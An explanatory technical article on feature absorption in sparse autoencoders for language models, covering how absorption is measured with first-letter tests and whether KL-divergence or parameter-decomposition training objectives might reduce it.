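# Measuring feature absorption when comparing sparse autoencoder training objectives

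## What is feature absorption, and which ways of training a dictionary are being compared?

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can name. One part appears to represent a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", but does not activate on some words that start with S because a more specific part, such as one for the word "short", represents the concept there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. Those autoencoders were all trained to reproduce the model's activations. It is an open question whether any of the other ways to train one leads to less absorption.

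### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The vector at a given layer is called the activation. Its individual coordinates rarely correspond to single concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that these directions can overlap slightly, which lets the space hold far more concepts than it has coordinates. If that is right, the activation on any one token is roughly a sum of a few concept directions, and interpreting it means identifying those directions.

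A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is an attempt to recover those directions. From an activation $a$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the firing strength of one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$ in proportion to its firing strength. The two directions can differ, and absorption depends on this. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, or applies some stricter cut-off, so most latents are exactly zero on most tokens. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, usually many times the length of the activation vector. The average number of latents active per token is the dictionary's L0.

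A dictionary has more directions than the vector has coordinates, so infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same vector, and most of them mean nothing. Limiting the number of active latents leaves only combinations of a few directions, which researchers hope will match the model's own concepts. Sparsity is a proxy for that match, which is what they want from the dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues use "feature" for a concept that the model represents and "latent" for a unit of the SAE, which may not match any feature. Earlier papers often used "feature" for both, which makes absorption hard to describe.

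### A latent for S that misses "short"

Spelling is a convenient place to look for feature absorption because a word's first letter is unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation on the word being spelled. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on these activations for each letter and used its direction as a stand-in for the true feature. They then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for the same model.

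In one of these dictionaries (layer 3, width 16k, L0 of 59), latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score as a classifier is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. In a sample prompt full of S-words, latent 6510 fires on every one except "short". The model still has the first-letter information for "short", since the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word.

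The geometry suggests that latent 1085 represents the first letter of "short" as well as the word itself. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity of the main latent, 6510, so a person skimming for S-latents would pass over it. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it fires on, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

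An ablation experiment supports this. Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter over the other letters fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, so the latent affects the spelling only through its small S-component.

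The table sets this arrangement beside the one that a person would have hoped for.

| Dictionary | Latent | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | general | all words starting with S | "starts with S" |
| Without absorption | specific | "short" | "short" |
| With absorption | general | words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| With absorption | specific | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

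Both dictionaries can reconstruct these words equally well, but with absorption "short" activates one latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty encourages absorption. The two concepts form a hierarchy in which "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent. In partial absorption, a milder version, the parent's latent still fires on the child's examples, but only weakly.

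### Absorption and feature splitting

A concept with one latent in a narrow dictionary often has several in a wider one. Researchers knew about this effect, called feature splitting, before 2024. In a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with upper-case "L". Each latent is still easy to describe, and combining the two recovers the concept of starting with L.

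Absorption makes the original concept harder to recover. Latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S", but it excludes "short" and any other words for which different latents have absorbed the "starts with S" direction. Recovering the full concept would require finding every absorbing latent, and each of those looks like a latent for something else. Chanin and colleagues reasonably class absorption as a bad form of splitting, but this means that a claim about splitting in general may or may not cover absorption.

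Splitting can also be harmful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole, even if the model uses that general category. Absorption would instead leave a latent that appears to detect all punctuation but misses some of it, such as commas.

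*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature absorption" differently, to mean that a parent and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction. The children lose their separate latents, whereas in the "short" case the child keeps its latent and the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Results about one kind of absorption don't necessarily apply to the other.

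### Why the silent cases matter

People usually work out what a latent means by looking at the examples on which it fires most strongly. This can reveal false alarms but not misses, because those examples never include inputs on which the latent failed to fire. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite that scores SAEs on absorption and seven other metrics, describes a "starts with S" latent that might fire on 95% of S-words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Someone who inspects such a latent this way will wrongly be confident that it fires on all S-words.

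Missing some first letters harms nobody, but Chanin and colleagues have in mind latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a detector needs to be reliable. A detector with random noise will eventually catch a repeated behaviour, and lowering its threshold can help. But an absorbed latent is at zero every time the child feature appears, so neither repetition nor a lower threshold helps. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model computes an answer through a small set of latents, because the set has to include absorbing latents that nobody would think to look for.

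Absorption should affect a classifier trained on many latents less than it affects a single latent, since with enough labelled examples the classifier can learn to count latent 1085 as evidence for S. Practical detectors may well take this form. In October 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a production deployment with Rakuten that detects personal information using probes built on SAEs. But such a classifier needs labels for the cases that matter, and SAEs were appealing partly because they might find concepts that nobody has labels for.

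### Squared error, KL divergence and mixtures of the two

An SAE's training objective combines fidelity (the reconstruction should be good) with sparsity (few latents should be active). The standard loss measures fidelity by squared error, usually abbreviated MSE for mean squared error:

$$L_{MSE} = \|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The second term sums the firing strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some architectures impose sparsity differently. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope, penalise the number of active latents more directly. All of these are MSE-trained dictionaries.

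Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, objected that squared error is the wrong goal. A direction can account for much of the error and hardly affect what the model goes on to predict, and a dictionary trained on MSE will spend latents on it anyway. Their alternative inserts the reconstruction $\hat a$ into the model in place of $a$, runs the remaining layers with the model's weights frozen, and compares the resulting distribution over next tokens, $\hat y$, with the original distribution $y$:

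$$L_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\|z\|_1.$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The sparsity penalty is the same as before, with $\phi$ in place of $\lambda$, so only the fidelity term has changed. The loss does not include the difference $a-\hat a$, so $\hat a$ can be far from the activation it replaces as long as the model's predictions stay close to the original ones.

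That freedom worried Braun and colleagues too. The later layers might reach the same predictions by a route that the original model never takes, in which case the dictionary would describe a computation that doesn't normally happen. They therefore tried a variant that also compares activations at the layers after the SAE. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the loss is

$$L_{KL+down} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

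The sum starts one layer above the SAE. Squared error is in this loss, but not at the SAE's own layer.

A third approach puts both kinds of fidelity at the same place. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, uses

$$L_{KL+MSE} = \tfrac12\left(\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}+10^{-8}},$$

plus whatever sparsity term the architecture needs. The ratio between squared error and KL varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers, so a fixed weight that suits one case would let one of the terms swamp the other elsewhere. Recomputing $\alpha$ on every batch gives the two terms equal size, and their average stays on the scale of the original MSE, which means that a sparsity penalty tuned for MSE training still works.

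Each step of training on KL needs two forward passes through the language model, one with the dictionary and one without, and a backward pass through the model. Karvonen estimates that this takes four times as much compute as standard training, before counting what standard training saves by storing activations and reusing them for several dictionaries. The proposed KL+MSE fine-tuning needs less compute because it trains on squared error as usual and switches to the mixed loss only for the last 25 million tokens, somewhere between 0.5% and 10% of a typical budget. A dictionary trained this way inherits its latents, and presumably much of its absorption, from the MSE stage, so its absorption score is weak evidence about what KL would do from a random start.

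Papers use the names of these training methods loosely. Karvonen describes Braun and colleagues' 2024 method as KL+MSE training, but their plain loss contains no squared error, and their variant includes it only at later layers. An argument about absorption that relies on removing squared error therefore applies to the plain loss but not to losses that combine KL with squared error.

### Splitting the weights instead

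Parameter decomposition breaks down a model's weights rather than its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction from the input and writes one direction to the output. On any given input, the model should need only a few components, meaning that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should barely change the output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) contends that on larger models the components are uninterpretable and edit the model poorly. The components are not latents, so a test that looks for silent latents must be adapted before it applies to them.

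### Other quantities called KL

KL divergence also appears in an older method for making autoencoders sparse, which doesn't involve a language model's predictions. This method compares each unit's average firing rate $\hat\rho_j$ with a low target rate $\rho$. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) gives the penalty as $\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j)$. Each term treats the two rates as the probabilities of heads for two coins and measures how much the two distributions differ, so a unit that fires at exactly the target rate adds nothing to the loss.

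*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses the same idea to keep image masks sparse. This KL replaces the sparsity term, while the KL in end-to-end training replaces the fidelity term, so one loss could include both.

In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a Gaussian distribution for each latent instead of a single value. Training still uses squared error for reconstruction, with a KL penalty that pulls each distribution towards a fixed prior. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, show that when the variance is fixed at one, this penalty reduces to $\tfrac12\|\mu\|_2^2$, where $\mu$ is the vector of latent means, so it becomes an ordinary penalty on large activations. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against splitting and absorption, reports a "KL Score" next to the absorption score. That score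 evaluates trained dictionaries and doesn't indicate how they were trained.

### The suggestion that another objective would help

Researchers who study absorption have suggested both KL training and parameter-space methods as possible ways to avoid it, but as starting ideas rather than results. The published support is indirect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, cite the absorption paper when they write that their framework "suggests solutions to issues like 'feature splitting'". A stronger argument, from the 2026 work on VPD, is that such methods should not split features at all, because the unneeded pieces have to be removable in any combination. Braun and colleagues found that directions in their KL-trained dictionaries cluster less tightly than those in standard ones, and took this as a sign of less splitting.

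All three statements are about splitting, and less splitting doesn't by itself imply less absorption. A dictionary could have no near-duplicate latents and still have a single S-latent that fails to fire on "short". KL-trained dictionaries also keep the sparsity penalty, which still favors firing one latent instead of two, at least somewhat. It is therefore a hypothesis that KL or parameter-space training leads to less absorption, and supporting it requires measuring absorption.

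The standard of comparison has also changed. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the newer collection, for the Gemma 3 models, was trained with a version of Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The loss therefore rises when a general latent in that part fails to fire on its feature, even if a more specific latent elsewhere covers the gap. The announcement cites reduced absorption as a documented benefit, while Google DeepMind (2025) says more vaguely that the technique "resolves certain flaws" in the original Gemma Scope. The newer collection still uses reconstruction error as its fidelity term. A KL-trained dictionary that beats the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs might still lose to an MSE-trained Matryoshka dictionary.

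## How do first-letter tests turn absorption into a number?

To count a latent's misses, a researcher has to know whether the concept is present in each input. For sarcasm or deception, that means paying people to label text, and the labellers will sometimes disagree. First letters need no human labelling because a program can check the token's spelling. A model's vocabulary supplies thousands of examples whose answers are certain. It also provides 26 parent features to test, each with many words whose latents might have absorbed it.

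First-letter tests require a model that encodes the spelling of its tokens. The model receives each token as a single unit, so it can learn spelling only indirectly during training. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with ten solved examples and found that it reliably names the first letter of tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer. Smaller models may encode spelling less well. Absorption and other scores that rely on labelled concepts follow different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, and *SAEBench* attributes this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling.

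First letters are also only one family of concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), which proposes dictionaries whose latents fire in groups, extends the test to ten other families, including weekdays, countries and animals.

### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues use single tokens that contain only English letters, with an optional leading space. They put each token into the template "{token} has the first letter: {capitalized_first_letter}", after a few completed examples, and the model has to supply the letter. They take the activation at the token's own position, not at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. They use 80% of the tokens for training and score dictionaries only on the other 20%.

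The first step is to train a probe for each letter on these activations. The test counts only the tokens whose first letter the probes detect correctly. If the probe for D fails to detect that a token starts with D, the model may not represent the letter in that activation, so its absence from the dictionary's output may not be the dictionary's error.

Chanin and colleagues then find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe. They train a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, rank the latents by weight, and train an ordinary classifier on the top $k$ alone. They start with $k=1$ and add a latent to the main set whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. For example, the separate latents for "l" and "L" both become main latents, so a token counts as a miss only if neither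 fires.

They then collect the misses, the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is zero. If a letter has more than 200 misses, they sample 200 at random and estimate the number of absorptions from those.

A miss alone doesn't show absorption, since the dictionary might have lost the letter altogether. Ablation tests whether some other latent has taken over. The quantity to watch is

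$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

where $g$ holds the model's raw scores for the next token, $y$ is the correct capital letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. If setting a latent to zero makes $m$ fall, the model was using that latent to spell the word. Before ablating anything, Chanin and colleagues add the dictionary's reconstruction error back into the model. Inserting the dictionary then changes nothing by itself, and any change in $m$ comes from the ablated latent.

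Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for every active latent, and each token may have dozens. Chanin and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of all the latents at once by adding up the gradient of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the latents' actual values.

A miss counts as an absorption if the latent with the largest effect passes two checks. Its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must exceed that of the next latent by at least 1.0. The score is

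$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of the probe's true positives}}.$$

The denominator includes every token the probe classifies correctly, and the main latents may also catch most of these. A rate of 5% for S therefore means that 5% of the S-words the probe classifies correctly passed every check. Absorption could explain a much larger share of the S-words that the main latents miss.

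### How firm the thresholds are

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by manually inspecting cases, and they describe each as roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results.

They say that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 for the F1 increase works well. In the dictionary with two L-latents, going from one latent to two raises F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. For N, which has no such split, every increase is below 0.01.

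The cosine threshold mainly saves compute by skipping latents that plainly don't contain the letter's direction, so that the slower ablation runs only where it might matter. Nearly any threshold between 0 and 0.05 should work equally well, because most of the detected absorbing latents have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15.

The required lead of 1.0 ensures that the effect is strong and comes from a single latent. Any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should work. In the "short" case, the absorbing latent has an effect above 6, and all the others are well below 0.5.

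They also tried a form of $m$ that subtracts the score of the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average score of the wrong letters. This form would detect a model switching to one particular wrong answer while its score for the right one stays the same. On layers 0 to 3, the two forms gave curves with nearly the same shape, and the form using the average gave slightly lower rates.

The F1 threshold matters more than the other two because it sets the border between splitting and absorption. Suppose a main latent has perfect precision and catches 80% of a letter's words, for an F1 of 0.889. Adding a latent that catches another 5% raises F1 to 0.919, a gain just over the threshold. A latent that has absorbed the letter for one word in twenty can therefore join the main set, and its words stop counting as misses. The rate mostly detects latents that each absorb a small part of the letter,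 such as a single word and its variants. For a rare letter, a few words might make up 5% of the total.

### Why ablation fails after layer 17

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and the original rate works only up to about layer 17. The dictionary operates on the activation at the word, but the model answers at the end of the prompt. Attention, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions, therefore has to copy information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt. Chanin and colleagues located this step with activation patching, which replaces activations at a chosen layer and position and measures how the output changes. On a sample prompt, it happened at around layer 18.

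Once the model has moved the letter information away from the word's position, it no longer needs that information there. Setting latents to zero at that position then barely changes $m$, so no latent's effect exceeds the next largest by 1.0, and the measured rate falls to zero however much the dictionary absorbs. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, where this test can't detect it. The cut-off layer depends on the model and the task, so anyone applying the original rate to another model first has to find the layer where the letter information moves.

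### SAEBench's absorption score

Chanin and colleagues also outlined a version without ablation. Besides failing in late layers, ablation is slow and requires a model that can reliably give the answer as a single token. The alternative is to measure how much of the probe's direction each latent writes. Let $p$ be the probe direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, both scaled to length one. The activation $a$ has a projection $a \cdot p$ on the probe, and a latent firing at strength $z_i$ contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. Its share is

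$$\frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{a \cdot p}.$$

This can be computed at any layer where the probe works. Chanin and colleagues suggested two further changes, letting several latents reach a required share together and letting the main latents fire weakly. They left all three changes out of their own rate because they wanted firm proof that absorption exists more than an estimate of its extent.

*SAEBench* adopts all three. Manual inspection had found absorption that the original rate missed. In some dictionaries, most absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents, or both.

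A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows how weak firing can arise. They trained a small SAE on artificial data with a parent and a child feature, and varied the parent's strength. The child's latent adds both features' directions to the reconstruction in a fixed ratio, so it can't match changes in the parent's strength, and the parent's latent makes up the difference. The parent's latent fires at 1.00 when the parent appears alone at full strength. When the child is also present, it fires at 0.22 for a parent strength of 1.0, at 0.12 for a strength of 0.9, and not at all for a strength of 0.75. The degree of absorption is the same in all three cases, but a test that requires the parent's latent not to fire at all would count only the last.

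The first steps in *SAEBench* are the same as before, with an 80/20 split of the vocabulary, a probe for each letter, and a k-sparse probe that adds main latents at the 0.03 threshold, up to $k=10$. A test token then gets a non-zero score if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents together write less of the probe direction than the activation contains: $\sum_{i \in S_{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p < a \cdot p$.
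3. Other latents write at least a proportion $\tau_{pa}$ of what the activation contains: $\sum_{i \in S_{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p \,/\, (a \cdot p) \geq \tau_{pa}$.

The set $S_{abs}$ holds the absorbing latents. To enter it, a latent must have a positive projection on the probe and a cosine similarity with it of at least $\tau_{ps}$, and only the $A_{max}$ latents with the largest projections get in. The token's score is

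$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

Tokens that fail a condition score 0. The dictionary's score is the mean over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. *SAEBench* plots one minus this score so that higher is better, and an absorption score of 0.1 appears as 0.9.

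Its appendix sets $\tau_{pa}=0$, $\tau_{ps}=-1$ and $A_{max}$ to the width of the dictionary, which makes the third condition much weaker than it looks. Every sum of positive numbers is at least 0, every cosine is at least −1, and no dictionary has more latents than its width. Any latent outside the main set therefore counts as absorbing if it makes any positive contribution along the letter's direction. The sum excludes negative contributions, so they can't cancel the positive ones.

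### Full absorption, splits and the k=1 probe score

A first-letter test can produce several scores. The one just described is the absorption fraction, also called the mean or mean fractional absorption. It estimates how much of the letter's representation in the dictionary comes from latents outside the main set.

Full absorption classifies each token as absorbed or not, and is closer to the original rate. The *SAEBench* appendix doesn't define it, but Dalili and Mahdavi do. A token counts as fully absorbed if all the main latents are below $10^{-8}$ (effectively off) and the latent with the largest contribution supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection and has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. The score is the share of the probe's true positives that meet these conditions. Like the original rate, full absorption requires one dominant latent, but it measures dominance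 by projection, so it has no layer limit.

Dalili and Mahdavi also compute the fraction under stricter rules than those in *SAEBench*'s appendix, although they describe these rules as the benchmark's own. They allow at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and require a joint share of at least 40%. They average within each letter and then across the letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6, so rare letters count as much as common ones. *SAEBench* averages over tokens instead.

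| | Original rate | Full absorption (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Fraction (*SAEBench*) | Fraction (Dalili and Mahdavi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | all at zero | all below $10^{-8}$ | write less than $a \cdot p$ | write less than $a \cdot p$ |
| Absorbing latents | one | one | any number | up to three |
| Minimum cosine with the probe | 0.025 | 0.025 | none | 0.1 |
| Minimum contribution | ablation lead of 1.0 | 40% of $a \cdot p$ | none | 40% of $a \cdot p$, jointly |
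| Value for one token | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

These details can matter a great deal. For one set of TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi report a mean fraction of 11.6% and full absorption of 22.0%. As they describe the rules, this can happen only if many absorbing latents have a cosine between 0.025 and 0.1, which is enough for full absorption but too low to count in the fraction. Otherwise, every token with full absorption would have a fraction of 1, and the mean fraction would be at least 22.0%. Absorbing latents typically have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, a range that includes values on both sides of the 0.1 threshold. On a published Mistral-7B dictionary, the mean fraction is 66.1% and full absorption is only 17.0%, as one would expect if most of the absorption there is partial or shared.

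The number of splits is the size of the main set. A value of one means that a single latent represents the letter about as well as several would, and a value of two might mean one latent for upper case and one for lower case. This number should appear beside any absorption score, because a latent that joins the main set can no longer count as absorbing. A dictionary could therefore lower its absorption score by dividing the letter among latents broad enough to join the main set. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports splitting and absorption separately for its dictionaries, which explicitly arrange latents as parents and children.

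The k=1 probe score is the F1 of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for the letter, so it measures how well a person could detect the letter by relying on one latent. Chanin and colleagues found that choosing the latent by the cosine between its encoder direction and the probe gives almost the same results, because most letters have an obvious candidate. Absorption and splitting both lower the score by reducing recall, the share of the letter's words that the latent catches. Firing on words with other first letters lowers it by reducing precision. Chanin and colleagues found high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same F1 for different reasons.

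*SAEBench* has another metric with a very similar name, the sparse probing score, which it also reports mainly for $k=1$. That score covers 35 classification tasks on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. It doesn't test first letters, so it can't replace the k=1 score here.

### One token under both metrics

All the numbers in this example are invented. The token is "silver", the probe recognises it as an S-word, and the activation's projection on the "starts with S" probe is 10. The dictionary has one main latent for S, whose cosine with the probe is 0.6. It also has a latent for "silver", with a cosine of 0.12, and a few unrelated latents that together add 0.8 to the projection by chance. Suppose each unit of projection a latent adds contributes 0.5 to the ablation measure $m$.

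First, let the main latent be off. The "silver" latent fires at 60 and writes $60 \times 0.12 = 7.2$ of the S-direction.

- Original rate: the token is a miss. Ablating the "silver" latent lowers $m$ by 3.6, and no other latent can lower it by more than 0.4. The lead is at least 3.2 and the cosine is above 0.025, so the token counts as an absorption.
- *SAEBench*: the main latent writes 0, which is less than 10, and the others write $7.2+0.8=8$. The score is $8/(8+0)=1$.

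The metrics agree. If the main latent instead fires weakly, at 3, it writes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, while the "silver" latent fires at 45 and writes 5.4.

- Original rate: a main latent is active, so the token isn't a miss. It counts as 0, and nobody runs the ablation.
- *SAEBench*: the other latents write $5.4+0.8=6.2$, and the score is $6.2/(6.2+1.8)=0.775$.

The "silver" latent supplies three times as much of the first-letter information as the main latent, but the original rate counts the token as a success. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. To test whether a latent works as a classifier, Chanin and colleagues recommend counting absorption only when the main latent doesn't fire at all, because a latent that fires weakly still detects the letter. To measure the overall level of absorption in a dictionary, they think a version that also counts cases where the main latent fires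 weakly may be better.

The table compares full absorption with three variations. In one, the main latent fires normally and the "silver" latent has absorbed nothing. In another, the "silver" latent and a latent for metals contribute equally to representing the letter. In the last, the dictionary fails to reconstruct the letter at all.

| Situation | Main latent writes | "Silver" latent writes | "Metals" latent writes | Unrelated latents write | Original rate | Full absorption | *SAEBench* fraction |
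|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing absorbed | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Main latent off | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Main latent weak | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Main latent off, two latents share | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Main latent off, letter lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When two latents absorb a feature together, both yes-or-no measures miss a clear case of absorption. Ablating either latent lowers $m$ by 1.8, so neither has the larger effect, and each supplies only 36% of the projection, less than the 40% that full absorption requires. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and the one for weak firing, and expect their rate to underestimate absorption.

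The *SAEBench* fraction errs in the opposite direction. It gives 0.10 to a token on which the dictionary behaves perfectly, because the unrelated latents count as absorbing. The error is larger in the last row, where the score is 1 even though no latent has taken over the letter. This happens because the formula divides by what the dictionary writes, regardless of how much of the activation's 10 that covers. A minimum share, such as the 40% in Dalili and Mahdavi's version, would bring this score down to 0.

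The fraction also has no causal check. A latent can write along the probe's direction without the model using that output. Ablation confirmed that the model uses it for "short", but scoring by projection means assuming this for every token.

Over a whole letter, the two metrics can differ greatly. Suppose the probe recognises 100 S-words, 75 in the first situation, 5 in the second and 20 in the third. The original rate is 5%. The *SAEBench* score is $(75 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 1 + 20 \times 0.775)/100 = 28\%$. Of those 28 points, 15.5 come from partial absorption, which the original rate doesn't count, and 7.5 come from words on which nothing was absorbed.

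## Does replacing reconstruction error with KL divergence remove the incentive to absorb?

Replacing reconstruction error with KL divergence does not remove the incentive to absorb in the simplest model of absorption. In that model, absorption lets a dictionary produce exactly the same reconstruction with less total firing, and KL divergence depends on the dictionary only through the reconstruction. KL does change how heavily training penalizes an error in each direction. This can determine which features get a latent and how far absorption goes when it causes some error.

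### A proof with two features

Chanin and colleagues prove their claim about sparsity for one parent feature, $f_1$, and one child feature, $f_2$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. The child never appears without the parent, so an activation contains both features with probability $p_{11}$, the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, and neither the rest of the time.

The proof compares a family of dictionaries with two latents each, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

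| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta=0$, each latent reads and writes its own feature. At $\delta=1$, absorption is complete. The child's latent writes the whole parent direction, and the parent's encoder subtracts the child, which keeps the parent's latent at zero whenever the child is present.

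If the activation is $f_1$ alone, the parent's latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. If it is $f_1+f_2$, the firing strengths are

$$z_1 = (f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot(f_1+f_2) = 1-\delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2\cdot(f_1+f_2) = 1,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2.$$

The child's latent adds exactly as much of the parent direction as the parent's latent leaves out. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity cost, the expected sum of the firing strengths, tells the dictionaries apart:

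$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

Each increase in $\delta$ lowers the sparsity penalty. With $p_{11}=0.05$ and $p_{10}=0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The entire decrease comes from examples where the child feature is present, on which the total firing drops from 2 to 1.

There is an obvious objection. The child's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, reaching a length of 1.41, and a long decoder direction is a cheap way to lower a penalty on firing strengths. Many dictionaries rule this out by fixing every decoder direction at length one. The child's latent must then fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, and the cost becomes

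$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)+p_{10}.$$

This still decreases as $\delta$ increases, because its slope is $p_{11}(\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}-1)$ and the fraction is always below 1. In the example it falls from 0.30 to 0.271, so a little over half of the original saving remains.

### Toy dictionaries that follow the proof

The probabilities in the example come from a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues. They placed four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space and trained a dictionary with four latents on 100 million artificial activations. One feature fired on 25% of activations and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. They then changed only the second feature, so that it fired only alongside the first, still on 5% of activations overall. The first feature's latent stopped firing on those examples,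 and the second feature's latent represented the first feature's direction as well as its own. The latents for the other two features still recovered them perfectly. The space had room for all four features and the dictionary had a latent for each, so neither crowding nor a shortage of latents can explain the result.

The experiment that varied the parent's strength closely fits the proof. With unit-length decoders, $\delta=0.78$ predicts that the child's latent fires at $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}=1.27$, and it fired at about 1.27. The predicted value for the parent's latent is the parent's strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative. This matches the observed 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for strengths of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75.

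$\delta$ stopped at 0.78 because a higher value would lower the sparsity penalty further but cause errors more often. When the parent's strength is below $\delta$, the child's latent adds too much of the parent direction, and the parent's latent can't fire negatively to remove the excess.

Another version let the child appear without its parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 and the child's at 1.05, which corresponds to $\delta=0.33$. Here the child's latent adds some of the parent direction on examples where the parent is absent, so absorption again increases reconstruction error. In both versions, the loss's fidelity term keeps absorption partial, and KL training replaces that term.

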